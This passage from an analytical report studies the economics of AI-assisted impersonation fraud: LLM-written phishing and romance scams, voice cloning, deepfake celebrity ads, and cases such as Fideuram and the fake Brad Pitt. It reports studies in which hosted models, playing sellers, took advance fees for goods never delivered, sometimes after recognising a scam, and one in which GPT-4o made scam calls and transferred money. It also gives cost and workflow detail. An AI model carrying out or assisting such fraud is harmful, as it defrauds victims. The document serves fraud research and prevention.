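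On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the trial, ten (46%) installed it for the model and four (18%) for the human. The participants also sent most of their messages to the model, which one described as "a very good listener".

That result depends on a difference of six people. The model also recommended a productivity tool, while the human partners recommended a puzzle, and some participants may have preferred the tool. Another ten people had dropped out for lack of time or interest. If none of them would have installed either app, the installation rates among everyone who enrolled would be 31% and 13%, and an offender has to count the people who drop out. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners also lacked the months of practice that a real fraudster has.

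The model scored clearly higher on emotional trust, such as whether the participant could confide in it, but the difference on reliability, such as whether it would keep a promise, was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.076). This distinction matters because people can enjoy a friendship without being willing to hand their savings to the friend. The participants also knew that both partners belonged to a study, which probably made an unfamiliar app seem safer than if a stranger had suggested it.

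The trial may understate how useful a model is for impersonating a singer. Fans are likely to mention songs and tours, and a language model probably knows more about those than a worker who was assigned the singer that morning.

### The cost of a complete fraud

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) goes beyond clicks and app installations and follows a fraud through to payment, but in a simulation. Ten commercially hosted models each played a marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 in advance and $35 on arrival. The furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer. The seller is a made-up person, so this is not strictly impersonation fraud, but the conversation should cost about the same.

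The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Squire's instructions to the seller never used the word "scam" and included nothing designed to get around the models' safety training. The seller refused to take part in 133 conversations and stopped to warn the buyer in another 63, together about 16% of the total. One model, xAI's Grok 4.7, accounted for 120 of the 133 refusals.

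Refusals protected some buyers. Others risked nothing because the seller agreed to accept payment only on delivery, which happened in 188 conversations. The models acting as sellers identified a possible scam in 472 conversations but took the money anyway in more than a quarter of them, sometimes after reasoning that they really would deliver the furniture.

Companies charge for models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Running models as both the seller and the buyer cost at most 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment, and a real offender would pay only for the seller. At 1.5 cents, one $35 payment would cover about 2,300 conversations, compared with about 38 if a person earning $5.47 an hour spent ten minutes on each buyer. At the model's cost, almost any reply would be worth answering under Herley's rule for when to pursue a lead, even for a prize of only $35.

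The 61%, however, does not indicate how many human buyers would pay. Squire told the simulated buyers to want the furniture and what would persuade them to pay. The most guarded buyers, who wanted evidence of a person they could find again, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud. Some sellers persuaded them by inventing a name and telephone number. One model gave these buyers a number in 16 conversations and received payment in all 16. But the buyers could not call the number, as a suspicious human could have.

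The token cost also excludes the cost of the marketplace account, the listing and cashing out. Payment typically came by the third exchange, but a romance scam can last for months, so 1.5 cents is far too low an estimate for a long one.

### Persuading people to give real money

The best evidence that a model can persuade people to give away real money comes from honest fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with a model raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher with the model than with the fundraisers, and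 those who donated also gave more. Both effects would increase the amount a fraudster takes per conversation.

This experiment was much larger than the WhatsApp trial and involved real money, but it is still an imperfect guide to fraud. Participants were giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity in response to a genuine request. A fraud victim sends their own money to an impostor whom an identity check would expose, possibly against the advice of a bank or relative.

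Fraudsters can also persuade people with promises that an honest charity can't make, such as profits or a romance with a film star. In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. If the same is true of requests for money, being free to lie gives fraudsters a considerable advantage.

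But an impersonator can't easily use the model's main strength, which is writing long messages quickly. In the opinion experiments, models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. An impersonator posing as a film star would face similar limits, because instant 300-word replies to every message would be unconvincing. The researchers did not repeat this test with donations, but a model used for impersonation would probably match a skilled human persuader rather than beat one. That would still be useful to an operation like the call centres in "Scam Empire", which could not recruit enough people who talked well.

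The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered the fundraising participants another £1. This hardly matters to an offender who wants a single payment, but an offender who wants a series of them would have to keep the conversation going, as the "retention" agents did by telephone.

### From a click to a payment

Heiding and colleagues had no measurement of how many clicks lead to income, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing. The share of clicks that lead to a sale ranged from 0.6% in the weakest industry to 7.9% in the strongest, with a median of 2.35%. They also assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. Under these assumptions, an offender with a 54% click rate would take in between $0.44 and $5.80 per recipient. Someone who spent about $16,000 developing the tool would have to write to 2,859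 people to break even under the most favourable assumption and 54,123 under the least favourable. None of these figures includes the labour of turning a click into a payment, which was most of the work in the call centres.

A higher click rate may not lead to more payments. If a model's better writing doubles the number of clicks, most of the additional people could be the kind Herley described, who respond but never pay. The offender would spend little on talking to them but would also earn little.

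Results also vary widely between groups of volunteers. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-generated phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers, about a fifth of the 54% click rate in the university trial. The 54% therefore can't be treated as a general rate, but because the emails and the recruitment also differed, the gap doesn't show that older people are safer.

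Victims are unusual people, or people at an unusual moment in their lives. Suppose one person in a thousand would send a large sum to someone posing as a celebrity. A trial with 101 participants would have about a one in ten chance of including any such person. Experiments of this size can show that models write competently, but include too few of these people to measure how often they actually pay.

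Yield could also fall as people learn. Good writing used to be weak evidence that a message was genuine, but it loses that value once anyone can produce it. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they calculate may last only until people and companies adapt. So far there is little sign that knowing about AI is enough to protect people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A broader rule, such as ignoring any private message from a celebrity, might work better, though people would also miss genuine messages.

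How much distrust an offender can withstand depends mainly on the cost of reaching people. With the median marketing figure, an automated email brings in about $1.73 per recipient, or $1.21 after a 30% cash-out fee, and costs about 14 cents, including a minute of the offender's time. Yield could fall by almost 90% before the emails lost money. In the illustrative campaign with cheap models, where the offender pays for advertising, yield could fall by 63% before the campaign lost money, or by 28% if the price of advertising also doubled.

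## How cheap voices and faces change the offender's work

A person who doubts a message, however well a language model wrote it, can ask to hear or see the sender. Fraudsters who had only text needed an excuse to refuse, such as a broken camera. With a voice clone or deepfake video, they can agree to the request. They can also make first contact with a fake voice or face, as in a phone call from a supposed minister or an advertisement in which a celebrity appears to speak.

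### How cloning works

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a typical voice-cloning system as having three parts. A speaker encoder turns a recording of a person into numbers that represent what is distinctive about their voice. An acoustic model uses those numbers to predict how the person would sound reading a given text. A vocoder turns the prediction into speech. Because the system has already learned from many other voices, a few seconds of audio can be enough to clone a new one.

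Needing only a small sample to clone a voice matters more for people who are only slightly public than for ministers and film stars, who had already been recorded for hours. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) notes that interviews, conferences and company videos supply recordings of anyone who often appears in public. An offender can now copy a company lawyer's voice almost as easily as a president's.

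A live conversation is harder to fake than a recording because the offender has to respond to the other person. One solution is voice conversion, in which software makes a speaker sound like someone else. The speaker can improvise, but the offender still pays for the speaker's time. According to Sun and colleagues, conversion carries over the tone of a voice and its average melody but does not reliably reproduce an accent. A gang that wants to sound like an Italian minister therefore probably still needs a fluent Italian speaker. Alternatively, a language model can compose the replies and a cloned voice can deliver them. This needs no human speaker, but the software has to process what the other person says and respond before the silence becomes suspicious.

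Video adds a face that has to match the voice in every frame. With a recorded clip, the offender can discard failed attempts and publish the best one, but a mistake on a live call happens in front of the victim.

Offenders don't have to build voice-cloning tools themselves, because companies sell them for legitimate uses such as accessibility tools. Offenders were using cloned voices before chatbots became popular. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who used a clone of its parent company's chief executive's voice.

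### What an automated call cost in 2024

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, measured the price of a fraudulent phone call made without a human caller. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation, to a web browser and told it to carry out five common frauds while a researcher played a credulous victim. In one fraud, the model introduced itself as John from Bank of America, obtained a password and a security code, logged in to the bank's real website and transferred money.

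The model succeeded in nine of 25 attempts, or 36%. The last column below shows what the same length of time would cost at $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing.

| Fraud | Successes in five attempts | Length of a successful call | Cost of the software | Same time at $5.47 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 | 122 seconds | $0.12 | $0.19 |
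| Gmail password | 3 | 112 seconds | $0.28 | $0.17 |
| Instagram password | 2 | 77 seconds | $0.19 | $0.12 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | 183 seconds | $2.51 | $0.28 |
| False tax official asking for a gift card | 1 | 86 seconds | $0.17 | $0.13 |

In four of the five frauds, the software cost more than a person on that wage. The bank transfer was expensive mainly because the model had to read the bank's long web pages. These prices cover only successful calls. If failed calls cost the same, each successful bank transfer would have cost about $12.55. By contrast, an automated email in 2024 cost 4 cents and replaced about $3 of labour. The main advantage of automated callers was that an offender could run many at once without recruiting or training anyone.

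These figures are now out of date, as much better models than GPT-4o have since appeared. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords. The experiment also left out persuading the victim, which is the hardest part of a real fraud. Researchers have continued to simulate such calls with AI agents, for example in *ScamAgents* (2025). In actual frauds, people seem to have stayed in charge. The best-documented cases of voice cloning involved several forged identities and a lot of planning.

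### Recorded fakes and live ones

An offender can show a recorded fake endorsement to any number of people, but the recording can't answer questions, so offenders use it to find leads for someone else to talk to. A live fake can answer questions, but it takes up the offender's time with a single person. Unless the call is automated and very cheap, it is only worth making to someone who can send a large sum or give access to something valuable.

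Fake recordings of celebrities became common early. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) classified 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. About 18% of the misuse was for scams or fraud, compared with 27% for manipulating public opinion. They describe advertisements with a faked celebrity promoting cryptocurrency or other investments as prominent in the data. In the fraud category, they counted 22 instances of impersonating a real person and only seven of using AI to produce or spread material in bulk. Across all categories, impersonation relied on audio in 28 instances, video in 21 and text in three.

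Those counts can't show how common each method was, because a fake film star is more likely to make the news than a well-written scam email. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of misuse may attract more attention. Still, it makes sense that fake celebrity advertisements came early, because they are short, footage of the celebrity is plentiful, and the audience can't interrupt. Most of the reported misuse needed little technical skill.

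The method has since spread to executives who are much less famous than film stars. Polizia di Stato's *Postale* reports that Italian police blocked 473 websites, accounts and advertisements for false investments that used the energy company ENI's name and its chief executive's image, often in deepfake video. It is less clear how much the video adds, since many people also believed earlier false endorsements that consisted of a photograph and an invented quotation.

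In July 2026, the FBI described a fraud that combines a recorded fake with personal contact. AI-generated videos on social media showed a senior FBI leader urging fraud victims to report their losses, and directed them to a copy of the bureau's complaint website. The fake form had fields for a name, telephone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, followed by a message that someone would be in touch. The form is an efficient filter in Herley's sense, because everyone who fills it in has already paid a fraudster and tells the offender roughly how much.

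### The calls in Guido Crosetto's name

In February 2025, several of Italy's richest businesspeople received calls from people claiming to be the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff. *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025) reports that the callers wanted about €1 million, supposedly to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. No such journalists existed, but Iran had released a real Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, weeks earlier.

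Most of the deception did not need a cloned voice. A fake secretary asked for mobile numbers, and a fake general supplied the bank details. Identity Week's *Audio deepfakes imitate Italian Defence Minister Guido Crosetto* adds that the calls seemed to come from the numbers of the minister's staff, and that one victim believed the Bank of Italy would repay the money. VnExpress's *Italian billionaires fall victim to AI-driven scam mimicking defense minister's voice*, citing the Financial Times, reports that callers posed as staff in multiple calls and as Crosetto in some. The cloned voice put the minister's authority behind a request that others had prepared. D'Alessandro could not establish whether the voice was a recording or live conversion.

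Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is the only person known to have paid. He sent nearly €1 million in two transfers, according to LaPresse's *Milan, Crosetto scam, Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025). ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reported that the gang allegedly asked him for another million. Investigators found the money in the Netherlands, and by 20 February €980,000 was being returned to him, according to ANSA's *Truffa del falso Crosetto, sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025).

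ANSA's two lists of people who were approached or questioned, plus Moratti, give a total of ten people or families. The single payment of €980,000 therefore averages €98,000 per target, compared with $80 per lead in the illustrative advertising campaign. The true average was lower if the gang also called people who never came forward. The gang persuaded a target to pay, but the freeze left it with almost no income.

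Crosetto's friends could check with him more easily than strangers could. One of them phoned him to ask why his secretary wanted a mobile number, and his office confirmed that nobody there had called. Crosetto said he did not know the person who paid, who had probably heard his voice only in broadcasts. A skilled mimic might also have fooled the victim, but few gangs have someone who can imitate a particular defence minister.

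The approach has continued in a cheaper form. *La denuncia di Palazzo Chigi* (Secolo d'Italia, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Italian prime minister's office warned of fake WhatsApp accounts asking businesspeople for money in the name of Alfredo Mantovano, one of its senior officials.

### Messages from American officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that offenders had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The offenders first sought access to the recipient's account. They established rapport, suggested moving to another messaging platform and sent a link that could give them that access. They could then approach the recipient's contacts or impersonate one of them. The FBI did not name any officials or give a figure for losses in its warning. Vicens (2025), in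 *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, noted that the bureau did not immediately say how many people had received the messages.

Newspapers soon identified two of the officials. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that senators, governors and business executives had received messages and calls in the name of Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, some in a voice that sounded like hers. One message asked for a list of people who might be pardoned, and another for a cash transfer. In June, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in The Washington Post. Neither newspaper reported that anyone had lost money.

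The FBI's December 2025 follow-up, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the activity back to 2023 and added officials' relatives and acquaintances to the list of targets. By then, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), some impostors only discussed current events or asked about policy, while others offered meetings with high-ranking officials or asked for personal documents or a wire transfer. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) had warned of a similar problem in Canada in June.

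A voice message falls between an advertisement and a live call. It is aimed at one person, but the offender records it in advance and so doesn't risk a delay or a wrong answer. It takes little money or work beyond choosing the recipient. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* describes messages tailored to the subjects the recipient worked on, such as trade or security policy, followed almost immediately by an invitation to an encrypted app. The cloned voice made the first contact more credible, but the offenders did the rest by text. The link that gives them access to the account works the same way whether or not the recipient has heard a voice.

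### The theft from Fideuram

In the clearest example of a cloned voice overcoming doubt, fraudsters took €95 million ($108 million) in February 2026 from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. He then had a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer whom, as Il Post reports, he knew personally.

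*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives further details from a Milan court's seizure order. The chairman noticed that the first message came from an unfamiliar number, but its tone and references persuaded him. The fake lawyer asked for a confidentiality agreement, then sent a forged power of attorney and payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead. Meanwhile, the bank's head of finance had received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive of Fideuram, saying that the chairman would soon be in touch about confidential transfers. When the chairman did get in touch, his request seemed to confirm that message, and eleven transfers left the bank in three days.

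The gang had therefore arranged for each person to receive confirmation from someone else. The voice was one of several confirmations, and Reuters' evidence that AI produced it comes from unnamed sources. Much of the plot is older than voice cloning. Williams describes a ring that persuaded company employees to send money for "secret" takeovers. One member of the ring was sentenced to 43 months in prison in the United States in 2018. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) cites earlier frauds that cost the Italian companies Sisal €5.5 million and Maire Tecnimont €18 million, and describes the cloned voice as a step beyond them.

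At sums like these, the price of a clone hardly matters. About €36 million was still missing in September, after banks and authorities in China, Portugal and Italy had recovered most of the rest. If each attempt cost €50,000 to prepare and a success left the gang with €36 million, the scheme would be profitable even if only one attempt in 700 worked. The gang lost far more to the recoveries than to the cost of software. The recoveries took more than half of the proceeds, whereas the underground payment services in "Scam Empire" charged 10 to 17%.

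Cheap voice cloning lets more gangs attempt this kind of fraud, because they no longer need a member who happens to sound like a particular lawyer. They can also choose the lawyer after choosing the victim. Cloning may have played the same role in two more bank frauds, of €24 million and €2 million, which il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported the day after the Fideuram theft became public.

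### Whether a voice earns more than text

None of these cases shows how many victims would have paid without hearing a voice, but the order of events suggests how the voice helped. At Fideuram, the call came after a message from an unknown number. Il Post reports that in a 2024 fraud that cost a British engineering company $25 million, an employee in Hong Kong distrusted a message about a confidential transaction until the chief financial officer seemed to authorize it in a video conference. According to Marchal and colleagues, the fraudsters had faked several of the employee's co-workers on that call. In both cases, the fraudsters made the request in writing, then used a voice or face to remove a reason to refuse it.

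The FBI's 2026 description of deepfake video fits this pattern. Offenders make some of their clips for private conversations, to "prove" that an online contact is a real person. A victim who asks for such proof is already talking to the offender, so the clip raises yield by keeping someone who would otherwise have left, not by bringing in a new lead. A text-only fraudster loses the people who insist on a call, so a clone should raise yield most where many potential victims check before paying.

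Voice cloning weakens incoming calls as a way to verify identity much more than outgoing ones. The FBI advises people to look up the supposed caller's number independently and call it, which works however good the clone is, as long as the real person answers. Asking about something only the real person would know can also work, because the offender has to learn that separately from cloning the voice. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* reports that a Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack in 2024 by asking about a book the impersonated person had recommended.

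Both checks favour people who have some connection to the public figure. A businessman can telephone a ministry, and an executive can recall a conversation with his boss. A fan who believes she is writing to a singer has no number to call and no shared memories apart from those in the messages. Asking to hear the singer's voice may have been the best test she had, and the offender can now pass it at very little cost.

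## Who is a suitable target

An offender who poses as a singer takes the singer's likeness and a fan's money. The fan is the target in the usual sense because she pays. But the offender needs the likeness first, so it makes sense to ask what makes both the likeness and the money worth taking.

Cohen and Felson identified four features of a suitable target. Value is what the target is worth to the offender. Inertia is how hard the target is to take, because it is heavy, like a refrigerator, or because its owner can resist. Visibility is whether offenders know about it, and access is whether they can get to it. Farrell (2010), in *Explaining and Sustaining Crime Drop*, refers to these features by their initials, VIVA. He also mentions Clarke's later list, CRAVED, which describes the products thieves steal most often as concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy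 to sell).

| Feature | The public figure's likeness | The audience member's money |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The trust and attention it attracts | Savings, plus whatever the person can borrow |
| Inertia | The work of making a convincing copy | Doubts, warnings from relatives, checks on payments |
| Visibility | Fame | Public posts, or a reply to an advertisement |
| Access | Published photographs and recordings | An open inbox, a social media feed, a telephone number |

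A copied likeness stays with its owner, unlike a stolen television, so many gangs can use one presenter's face on the same day without the presenter noticing. This makes a likeness extremely concealable in Clarke's sense.

Generative models mainly reduce the inertia of a likeness, meaning the difficulty of imitating it. Their effect on the person being deceived is narrower. They can remove some of her reasons for doubt, but they don't increase her savings, and strangers could already message her.

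### Which faces offenders choose

If a short sample is enough to clone anyone's voice, having more recordings should no longer make a film star easier to impersonate than a dentist. Fame should then matter only because it gives the impersonator a trusted identity and a larger audience.

British fraud reports give rough evidence that fame and plentiful recordings don't alone determine whom fraudsters impersonate. Greeves (2024), in *Warning*, counted how often reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, mentioned each of 165 public figures in 2022 and 2023. Martin Lewis, a financial journalist and broadcaster much better known in Britain than abroad, accounted for 1,151 of the 3,551 mentions. Adele had 97 and Ed Sheeran 40, although both are world-famous and have recorded far more than a fraudster needs. The analysis came from MoneySavingExpert, the website Lewis founded, and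 his followers may be unusually likely to report fraud. But he also came first in 2024, when his identity featured in 44% of 537 reports about advertisements that used someone else's name, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Martin Lewis says Meta scam ads stealing his name*.

Taylor Swift came second in the earlier count, with 771 mentions, but frauds involving touring musicians often offer tickets, and someone selling nonexistent tickets doesn't have to pose as Swift. More than 600 Lloyds Bank customers lost an average of £332 this way. Victims reported losing over £20 million to scams featuring Lewis in the two years, or roughly £17,000 per mention. The two figures come from different sources, and people are more likely to report large losses to the police, but the gap is still plausible because a ticket's price limits the loss, while an investor can keep putting in more.

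The trust people place in the impersonated person therefore has to suit the request. In *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025), Lewis says that he probably represents a "trusted financial source" in these advertisements, while Elon Musk represents "huge wealth". Lewis also suspects that gangs record how many people each celebrity attracts and how many of them go on to pay. The marketers in "Scam Empire" had a reason to keep such records, because they earned their fee only when someone made a deposit.

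The person impersonated must also be someone whom people in the victim's country trust. *Beware these AI-generated scam ads falsely featuring Martin Lewis* (Sproson, 2026) describes a fake news story that circulates worldwide with different faces in different countries. British readers might see Lewis, Nigel Farage or Piers Morgan. A reverse image search suggested that its makers had started from footage of a 2012 debate between American presidential candidates. When replacing a face costs almost nothing, offenders can design the fraud before deciding which celebrity to impersonate.

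Scammers can also use fake endorsements from several celebrities to reinforce one another. A 61-year-old former police officer saw Keir Starmer and Piers Morgan appear to discuss investment bonds in a Facebook advertisement, and later that day saw Lewis appear to promote the same bonds. She took both for genuine news and lost £2,350, according to Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*.

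### A star, an official, a dead celebrity and an invented expert

The claim that fame now matters for trust and reach, but no longer for obtaining recordings, is easier to accept for television presenters than for other kinds of people.

A global star is widely recognised, but most people know that a Hollywood actor doesn't write privately to strangers, so they ignore the message. The implausible claim therefore filters out everyone except the people most likely to be deceived, as in the Nigerian scam emails that Herley discusses. Cheap cloning changes little here, because recordings of stars were already plentiful.

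Impersonating a local official with a few thousand followers used to be harder and hardly worth the effort, but it is now easy. Hello Rayo's *Surrey man loses £20,000 in deepfake scam* reports that a campaign by Surrey's police and crime commissioner, Lisa Townsend, included a deepfake of her to show the danger.

At the prices in the illustrative campaign, such an official may now be worth impersonating too. Suppose the official has 5,000 followers and 100 of them reply to a message. Producing the material and talking to those 100 people would cost $3,200 with human labour. With cheap models it would cost $100, plus about $200 to tailor a message to every follower. If one follower in 10,000 would pay, the expected income after cash-out is $1,400, so the campaign would lose money with human labour and make about $1,100 with models. The offender would find no victim about 60% of the time, but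 could try again with other officials. Some followers could check the message by telephoning the town hall, which would reduce this income, perhaps by a lot.

Offenders also seem to use the names of people who are not known worldwide. In November 2026, a court in Benin heard a case of alleged fraud in the name of Claudine Talon, the country's former first lady. Tognon (2026), in *Bénin : une arnaque au nom de Claudine Talon devant la Criet*, reports that a woman said she had paid 910,000 CFA francs, about €1,400.

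The 20 people Action Fraud's reports mentioned most often in 2022 and 2023 were all alive. This suggests that recordings aren't the main attraction for offenders, because a dead celebrity may have left decades of them and still be loved. A dead actor can't plausibly recommend a new trading platform or fall in love with a fan. But an offender could still pretend to sell the actor's possessions or collect for his charity, and the actor couldn't post a warning.

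Fraudsters may take most of the money through an invented expert, even though he has no fame, no recordings and no real counterpart who might complain. In August 2023, for example, Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton, saw a Facebook advertisement in which a deepfake of Martin Lewis promoted an investment scheme supposedly run by Elon Musk. Healey left his contact details, and within ten minutes someone called and put him in touch with "Carl", who claimed over 20 years' experience as a financial adviser.

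Carl first had Healey invest £1,000, which Healey then appeared to get back. Healey next transferred £5,000, his entire life savings, and Carl told him he had to invest £10,000 more to recover it. Healey eventually took out four loans totalling £70,000, and stopped only after his son overheard rap music during one of Carl's calls and told him to go to the police. He lost £76,000, according to the BBC's *'I was scammed out of £75k by Martin Lewis deepfake advert'*. Two lenders cancelled their loans, but he still owed £20,000 plus interest to two others.

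Healey left a telephone number because he saw Lewis's face, and Carl then persuaded him to hand over the money. A still photograph can be enough for the first step. Coast FM's *Radio DJ's parents conned out of £20,000* (2026) describes a couple whose losses began with an advertisement containing only a photograph of Lewis. A man called "John" then telephoned them daily for several weeks.

Recordings were probably never essential to false endorsements, though they mattered for frauds that needed a convincing voice, such as a call from a minister. Fame isn't essential either. Workers in the scam compounds build trust with invented characters, but it takes them weeks. As language models lower the cost of that work, impersonating a famous person could become less valuable to offenders even though it is easier to do.

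### A false romance with Brad Pitt

Much of the trust in a public figure comes from one-sided attachment, which psychologists call a parasocial relationship. After years of watching a presenter, a viewer can feel that she knows him, although he has never heard of her. Brad Pitt's representatives condemned scammers for exploiting this "strong bond between fans and celebrities" (Mouriquand, 2025, *Brad Pitt responds to French woman scammed by his AI likeness*).

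This kind of attachment helps an impostor because a fan expects a star to know nothing about her. To pass as an old friend, an offender would have to know things that only the friend knows. The attachment can also override what people have learned about fraud. Healey told Lewis he had heard him say on television that he never endorses products. In Sproson's guide *Martin Lewis scam adverts*, a reader describes an 85-year-old mother who would not believe an advertisement was a scam because "Martin Lewis says it's a good money-earner".

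The best-known false relationship of this kind cost a French interior designer, known publicly as Anne, about €830,000. Someone posing as Brad Pitt's mother first contacted her on Instagram after she posted pictures from a skiing holiday, according to the Inquirer. Mouriquand's *Viral scam* reports that the "mother" told Anne she was exactly the woman her son needed, and that messages from "Pitt" soon followed. Anne, who was 53 and divorcing a wealthy entrepreneur, at first thought it was ridiculous. Over the following year, "Pitt" sent her declarations of love and proposed marriage.

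The requests for money started small. "Pitt" said he was sending luxury gifts on which Anne had to pay customs charges, reportedly €9,000 for one handbag. He then sent AI-generated photographs of himself in hospital with kidney cancer. He said he could not pay for treatment because his former wife Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts. Anne had doubts, but a "doctor" emailed to say that Pitt was fighting for his life, and she transferred around €800,000 to an account in Turkey. Her daughter had warned her, but Anne realised the truth only in the summer of 2024, when the press published pictures of the real Pitt with his partner.

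The images supported a story that Anne already had reasons to believe. Tom's Hardware's *Scammer uses AI-generated images of Brad Pitt to swindle over $850K* describes an extensive text relationship alongside the images. Anne gave the messages much of the credit, telling French television that few men write like that. The photographs probably made the illness more convincing, as a clip does for a doubtful online contact, but the scammer also had to invent a doctor to reassure her.

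A similar case in Spain suggests that the relationship can work without them. García-Trevijano (2026), in *The ‘fake Brad Pitt’ romance scam goes to trial in Granada*, describes 17 defendants accused of taking over €314,000 from two people who believed they were in a relationship with Pitt. The alleged offenders contacted the victims on social media and tailored their excuses to each one. They told a woman from Granada that Pitt needed to invest in a film he would shoot there. The charges include forgery and money laundering, so some of the 17 may have handled documents or payments rather than conversation, and a language model could not easily have replaced those people.

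Recovering Anne's money has been difficult. Police in La Réunion opened an investigation in January 2025 and tried to trace the accounts that received the transfers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025). A private investigator said the fraudsters were three men in their twenties in Nigeria. Nigeria's anti-corruption agency replied that it could investigate only if someone submitted a petition. By February 2026 Anne was preparing to sue several banks, according to fnnews' *French woman in her 50s loses €830,000 to 'fake' Brad Pitt* (2026). She has since filed a complaint against two of them for approving 18 payments without question, even though the payments carried unusual references to a kidney operation, Bidard reports in *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks*.

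After Anne's television interview in January 2025, strangers harassed her online, and Toulouse's football club and Netflix's French account made jokes about her. The broadcaster withdrew the programme. Public ridicule and harassment help offenders by giving other victims a reason to stay silent.

### What the copied person loses and can do

Impersonated public figures lose time and money as well as some control over their name. Lewis pays for the equivalent of one full-time worker to deal with the advertisements. Fake articles about Ben Fogle, a British television presenter, claimed that the authorities were prosecuting him for revealing a cryptocurrency secret. Worried family friends contacted him, and even his mother believed the articles. Both men have also had to hear from people who lost their savings and say they trusted "them".

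The simplest remedy for an impersonated celebrity is to warn the audience, as Fogle did on Instagram, where he has 639,000 followers. Lewis can give a clearer warning than most celebrities because he never appears in advertisements, so any advertisement that shows him is fake. Even so, one reader quoted by Sproson tried to pay £200 into a scheme using Lewis's name, and remembered the rule only after his bank declined the payment. A film star who is paid for genuine endorsements can't offer such a rule without giving up that income.

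Removing the material is harder because the copied person often can't find it. Fogle hired a legal team to trace the advertisements, but the team saw none of them, apparently because the offenders had aimed them at particular users. Facebook removed fake articles after his lawyers wrote to it, but the articles soon reappeared. Fogle came to think the effort was hopeless. The Swedish presenter Jenny Strömstedt answered one of the advertisements under another name and confronted the man who telephoned her. She found this satisfying but expected him to call the next number in his spreadsheet.

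Martin Lewis sued Facebook for defamation in April 2018, after more than 1,000 false advertisements had appeared in a year. Lewis Silkin's *Martin Lewis and Facebook settle scam ads defamation claim* explains that he would have had to prove that the advertisements had seriously harmed his reputation and that Facebook was liable for the harm. Harm to reputation is an awkward test for this fraud, because the advertisements work only while people still think well of him.

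Facebook settled with Lewis in January 2019. *Martin Lewis settles lawsuit as Facebook agrees to donate £3m* (Mason, 2019) reports that the company agreed to give the charity Citizens Advice £2.5 million in cash and £500,000 in free advertising for an anti-scam project. It also agreed to create a reporting tool for British users, with a team to handle their reports. Facebook has since introduced facial recognition. Lewis said the donation was far more than he could have won in court, but by April 2026 he was calling the problem "worse than ever". The settlement funded help for victims, but Lewis still depended on the platforms to remove the advertisements.

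### Who is approached and who pays

The profit formula has separate terms for the number of people approached and the share who pay. Surveys suggest these also depend on different factors.

*Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting* (Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig, 2010) used a survey of 922 adults in Florida from 2004 and 2005. About 15% said someone had tried to defraud them as consumers in the previous year, and 3% said it had happened online. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to report an online attempt, but hours spent online and purchases from websites fully accounted for these differences. Buying from websites raised the odds of an attempt by 290%.

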